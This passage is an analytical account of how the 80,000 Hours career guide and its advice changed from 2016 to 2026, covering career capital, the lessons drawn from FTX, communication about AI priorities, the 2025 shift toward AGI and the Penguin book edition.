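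The organisation itself has become more confident. In *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2026), it wrote that the guide has a "very outsized impact" among its programmes, both in engagement hours and in hours weighted by impact, but gave no figures for either. It also credited the guide with "hundreds (if not thousands!)" of plan changes over the years. Hundreds is plausible, but thousands looks high, because 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 plan changes from all its programmes by the end of 2022 and put the true total at around 2,000.

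A randomised test would have been more convincing. 80,000 Hours was already running such tests on its website in 2022, to see which small changes got more people to sign up, and it could have sent some newcomers to the guide and others to key ideas. Within weeks, it would have learned which one people read for longer. Measuring the effect on career changes would have taken years and far more people, because only about 1 in 300 newsletter subscribers had made a career change that 80,000 Hours counted as significant, according to a 2022 comment by Todd. Telling a rate of 1 in 300 from a rate of 1 in 400 would take roughly 66,000 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. The newsletter gained 167,000 subscribers in 2022, so 80,000 Hours had enough newcomers for such a test, though it would also have had to find out whether they changed careers.

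## What changed in the advice, and how much weight AI received

When 80,000 Hours revised the career guide in 2023, it kept the old order. The first of the twelve parts is about what makes a dream job, the next five are about which problems and jobs do the most good, and the four after that are about personal fit, skills and planning. The last two are about getting a job and how community can help.

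80,000 Hours listed seven changes, but it's unclear what was new in some of them. It improved its advice on personal fit and exploration, extended the article on career planning and added newer papers and data, but it didn't say what readers should now do differently. The new sections on careers in policy, community-building and building organisations mostly brought the guide into line with the key ideas page, which had already backed AI policy and community-building.

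### Career capital

The change to the advice on career capital is much better documented, and it shows how long 80,000 Hours left up advice it no longer believed.

The 2016 guide encouraged readers to build *flexible* career capital, meaning skills and connections useful in many jobs. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career capital*, a summary of that advice, explains that the less sure people are about their future career, the more it helps to keep their options open. Good ways to do so included working for a high-performing organisation, graduate study in a quantitative subject and learning transferable skills.

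By December 2017, 80,000 Hours had noticed that its advice was leading some of its engaged readers to focus on consulting, software engineering and tech startups. It thought these were rarely the best early options for someone who wanted to work on its top problems. It blamed this partly on misunderstanding, but admitted that the guide overemphasized flexibility. It had also put consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of its career ranking.

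80,000 Hours thought that most people should try to enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate school. Someone who already wants to work on AI policy will usually learn more of what they need, and meet more of the right people, in a junior policy job than in a consultancy, and they may also do some good in the meantime. The organisation also thought that some priority paths needed people soon, so a year of work now was worth considerably more than a year later.

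80,000 Hours planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the guide's article later that year. By December it had drafted two long articles but published neither, because Todd didn't have enough time to write. After what it called fair criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had added a note to the top of the old page, and said it should have done so a year earlier. This was a good reason to replace the guide, unrelated to its tone. It also makes the 2022 book giveaway look worse, since 80,000 Hours was sending out thousands of copies of the 2016 text, which presumably still contained the old advice.

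In the 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours stopped calling it a mistake not to get transferable career capital and told readers to focus on "getting good at something that's useful". The concrete suggestions changed less than the principle. The audio summary of *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* still recommends working at high-performing organisations and doing graduate study in subjects such as economics, though its examples of skills are now information security and expertise on China. It also tells readers to be careful with humanities PhDs, charity jobs and vocational qualifications.

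The new rule led to a series of articles. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) said that networking and gaining credentials become much easier once a person has something useful to offer. It attributed the focus on skills partly to discussions with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who had written about choosing a career by the aptitudes it builds.

The advice has since changed again. In 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, part 7 of the current guide, which dates from May 2026, Todd warns against both building too little career capital and spending too long building it. A woman called Kate went to work at a non-profit straight out of university, hit a ceiling, and moved to the corporate sector for several years. She thinks she would have done better to start there, which is close to the old advice. Going directly into the field worked for Daniel Ziegler,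 who could code and wanted to do AI safety research. Instead of taking a normal software job, he asked Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, how to get started. He studied with a housemate for six weeks and got a job on OpenAI's safety team.

Todd suggests that readers choose between these approaches by comparing how much career capital they would gain with how long they'd have to use it. AI makes that time hard to estimate. If everything is going to change in five years, there's much less time to use new career capital. Even then, Todd argues, it's worth spending one year on training that makes someone 30% more productive for the other four, because that gives 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work instead of 5. The training breaks even if it raises productivity by 25%, compared with about 11% if the person has ten years.

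This assumes that someone achieves nothing while training and that all working years matter equally. Todd expects the most important moments to come late, when people deploy truly advanced systems or sign key treaties, which makes training look better. He also mentions that college graduates earn around 50% more than high school graduates, but on a five-year horizon a gain of that size justifies finishing only for students who are nearly done. A student who gained 50% from finishing would come out ahead with one year left (4 × 1.5 = 6, compared with 5 for leaving now) but behind with two (3 × 1.5 = 4.5). Todd tells readers not to be certain that the horizon is so short, and that uncertainty is probably the better reason to stay in college.

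Transferable skills have also returned to the advice. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, part 8 of the current guide, lists four tests for a skill: whether it's useful in the most impactful jobs, quick to learn for its value, transferable, and likely to become more valuable because of AI. The advice still differs from 2016 because usefulness in high-impact jobs is now one of the tests. But the old argument for flexibility was that people don't know what they'll be doing later, and AI has made that even harder to predict.

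### Avoiding harm after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors then charged its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours had presented him on its website as a positive example of earning to give and interviewed him on its podcast. It called featuring him so prominently "a mistake we deeply regret". It removed most references to him, kept his profile and the podcast page online with notes about the collapse, and changed how it vets such stories.

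In the 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours put more emphasis on avoiding harm and discussed Bankman-Fried in the part on earning to give, by then as "a cautionary tale". It also added character to the components of career capital. The current version tells readers to think about the character of their future colleagues and whether a job's incentives will push them in a bad direction. 80,000 Hours didn't say it added character because of FTX, but the timing suggests a connection.

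The key ideas page had already advised moderation, but FTX gave 80,000 Hours a reason to stress it more. In the same review, it also disclosed that one of its advisers had been too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person being advised published the research to advance their career and later regretted it, fearing that it could help someone develop dangerous technology.

### How much did 80,000 Hours focus on AI?

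In November 2019, an Effective Altruism Forum user complained that 80,000 Hours had "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". The user thought the key ideas page dismissed climate change and nuclear war as not neglected enough and rated biorisk below AI. 80,000 Hours replied that only two of the nine priority paths on the page were directly about AI safety.

These descriptions are compatible. The page put AI first among the world's problems, but most of the jobs it suggested were not in AI, so a reader's impression would depend a lot on whether they remembered the list of problems or the list of jobs.

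In early 2020, Brenton Mayer tried to find out how common the impression was. According to 80,000 Hours, he informally asked several highly engaged members of the community how important they thought the organisation considered AI compared with other longtermist priorities, then asked staff for their actual views. The community members overestimated how much 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to those other priorities, by a factor of 2 to 5. For example, if staff thought an AI job was worth twice as much as a similar job in biosecurity, these people would have guessed four to ten times as much. They also thought 80,000 Hours wanted about twice as large a share of the community working on AI as it did.

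"Several" people is a very small sample, and highly engaged members aren't typical readers. But they knew the organisation well, and if even they were wrong by a factor of two or more, it had a real communication problem. The poll covered only longtermist priorities, so it didn't compare AI with global health or animal welfare.

It also doesn't show that the key ideas page was to blame. 80,000 Hours thought it had given the wrong impression from about 2017 to 2019, and for most of that time its main introduction was the old career guide. Its podcast, advising and forum comments could all have contributed.

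During the same years, 80,000 Hours became more selective about whom it encouraged to do technical AI research. In early 2018, some key people in the field told it that researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so PhD programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours set the bar at the top ten in its career review, though it remained unsure. It said that the higher bar led to fewer plan changes into this work. 80,000 Hours was therefore telling many readers that AI mattered most when it wouldn't have recommended the main technical path to them.

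### The correction

80,000 Hours decided against publishing a blog post saying that most people in effective altruism shouldn't work on AI. An earlier post of that kind, about earning to give, had made a much stronger impression than 80,000 Hours intended. AI was still the problem it ranked highest, so it didn't want to put people off working on it.

80,000 Hours published broader lists of problems and career paths, some of which it had been considering before the poll. Wiblin (2020), in *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems*, argued that many people who wanted to improve the long-term future were too focused on a handful of organisations, which couldn't hire thousands of them any time soon. *What will 80,000 Hours provide and not provide* put roughly half of the organisation's effort on priority paths, about 30% on other ways of addressing its priority problems, and 20% on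 a wider range of roles and problems. AI appeared in the first two groups, so readers still couldn't work out its share.

80,000 Hours also aired doubts about the case for working on AI in a podcast interview with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to 80,000 Hours Podcast (2020), Garfinkel thought the classic arguments about AI risk hadn't had enough scrutiny, but he supported expanding the field and considered AI among the very best things to work on.

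By July 2022 the organisation thought it had, if anything, overcorrected. It added a note to its account of the mistake, calling AI safety "probably the most pressing problem of our time" and saying that its recent content had probably underemphasised how high a priority AI was. It didn't mention a second poll, so this was probably the staff's own impression.

### From the 2023 guide to a focus on AGI

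In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said the revised guide was "more upfront" than the old one about the organisation's focus on existential risk, which it justified by the effect on future generations. But the guide introduced this focus gradually, and it also covered global health, animal welfare and other causes.

In the audio summary of *The world's biggest problems*, part 5 of the 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours starts with people in rich countries who work on health, poverty and education at home. It then argues that health in poor countries is a bigger and more solvable problem, before introducing existential risks and smarter-than-human AI. In the written version, it promises to explain why AI "might be an even bigger deal" than ending diarrhoea or achieving world peace. A newcomer could follow the early steps of the argument without first accepting longtermism, which the key ideas page had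 put near the top.

80,000 Hours gave AI much more weight in early 2025, when it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its main reasons were that AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, that people could still influence the laws and norms around it, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to get more people to do so.

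80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and still did, but it now said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI. It told readers not to expect new articles on such topics for the foreseeable future. It kept the existing articles online but warned that it might promote them less. New work would be judged by how much it would help AI go better, not by how much it was about AI, so biosecurity could still qualify where AI makes the risks worse.

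A user called Rocky objected in response to the forum version of the announcement, and wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name and keep at least a small version of the original organisation. Rocky argued that smaller groups couldn't quickly replace thirteen years of refinement, trust and search rankings. Rocky also argued that if AGI really was five years away, the world would also need nuclear and biosecurity experts doing their best work now, whether or not they believed in short timelines.

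In its reply, 80,000 Hours agreed that such work was important and said it had considered a separate website. But a new site wouldn't settle what to do with its existing staff and site, which didn't convey how urgent it thought AI was. It also pointed out that the career guide would remain central content and would still help people compare problems for themselves. That answers part of Rocky's worry, but it doesn't help someone who finishes the guide, decides on nuclear security and then finds that nobody is updating the detailed advice.

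The original announcement described AGI by 2030 as plausible. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. Its strategy stayed the same. That May, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote on its strategy page that the dangers of advanced AI were the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It still described itself as cause-neutral because it would change its focus if it stopped believing this.

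The website also now has a separate AI section, with guides on when AGI might arrive and how not to lose a job to AI. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused career paths and eight others, compared with two AI-focused paths out of nine in 2019. A count of menu items is only a crude measure of emphasis, though, and factory farming, global health and climate change were still among the "core problems".

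80,000 Hours had also removed "meta" problems, such as building effective altruism, from its main list, for simplicity and clarity, it said. In 2019, though, it had suggested them to people who doubted that anyone had found the most pivotal problem yet.

### The Penguin edition

80,000 Hours went ahead with a general careers book despite the new strategy. In 2025 it explained that the text was nearly ready, that it had a book deal, and that getting more people to think about the impact of their careers would also help with its narrower goals. Todd then spent most of a year revising the text, and Penguin published it in May 2026.

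In *I'm publishing a book*, Todd said the biggest changes were about AI. The three new chapters cover the most valuable skills as AI advances, the most pressing AI risks, and how to make career decisions. He also updated the advice on career capital and job hunting.

Bella and 80000_Hours still described the book as "cause-agnostic". They wrote that a new book about careers in the age of AI might well have been more popular, but would have taken about four times as long and might not have turned out as well. The organisation also had separate material for people who wanted to work on AI risk, and it didn't think short timelines were certain. When people asked why the title wasn't "20,000 Hours", they answered that a career would still be someone's best chance to have an impact even if the next five to ten years were crucial.

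80,000 Hours wanted to reach far beyond its existing audience. Surveys suggested that over 95% of college graduates had never heard of the organization. The self-published book had reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped for about 200,000 within two years.

Penguin's page for *80,000 Hours* calls it an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller and quotes praise from writers including Cal Newport, Steven Pinker and Hannah Ritchie. The bestseller label is better evidence of demand than the quotes, which the publisher chose because they were favourable. But 80,000 Hours had asked its supporters to preorder, partly because most bestseller lists count preorders as first-week sales, so it is hard to tell from early sales how many people the book reached beyond those supporters.

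Penguin's marketing for the book also gives AI less weight than 80,000 Hours does. Penguin promises an "AI-proof career" and says that having a positive impact might involve focusing on unregulated AI "as much as on climate change", whereas 80,000 Hours puts AI well ahead of climate change.

### The guide and the advanced series today

The online guide has grown along with the book. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours listed fifteen parts and an appendix. Most of the twelve parts from 2023 are still there under the same or similar titles, and the main differences are these:

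| 2023 guide | Guide online in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 7, on which jobs put people in a better position | Part 7, on career capital, and part 9, on which jobs best advance a career |
| Part 9, on being more successful in any job | Appendix |
| Part 12, on how community can help | No part with this title |
| – | Part 8, on the most valuable future skills |
| – | Part 11, on when to settle in a career |
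| – | Part 12, on making career decisions |
| – | Part 15, on networking |

None of the fifteen titles mentions AI. The chapter on AI risks that Todd announced is presumably part 5, on the world's most pressing problems. That part has a new title and a bolder tone, and 80,000 Hours describes it as "unabashedly opinionated" in the introduction to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems*.

The advanced series is no longer on the menu under that name, but 80,000 Hours almost certainly still offers it as "Foundations". The topics overlap, and 80,000 Hours' archive page *Effective Altruism* dates Foundations' first publication to May 2023, the month of the revised guide's soft launch. The Foundations article on career exploration is subtitled "when should you settle?", which is nearly the title of the guide's new part 11, so the revised guide may now include some of the material that once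 replaced the original.
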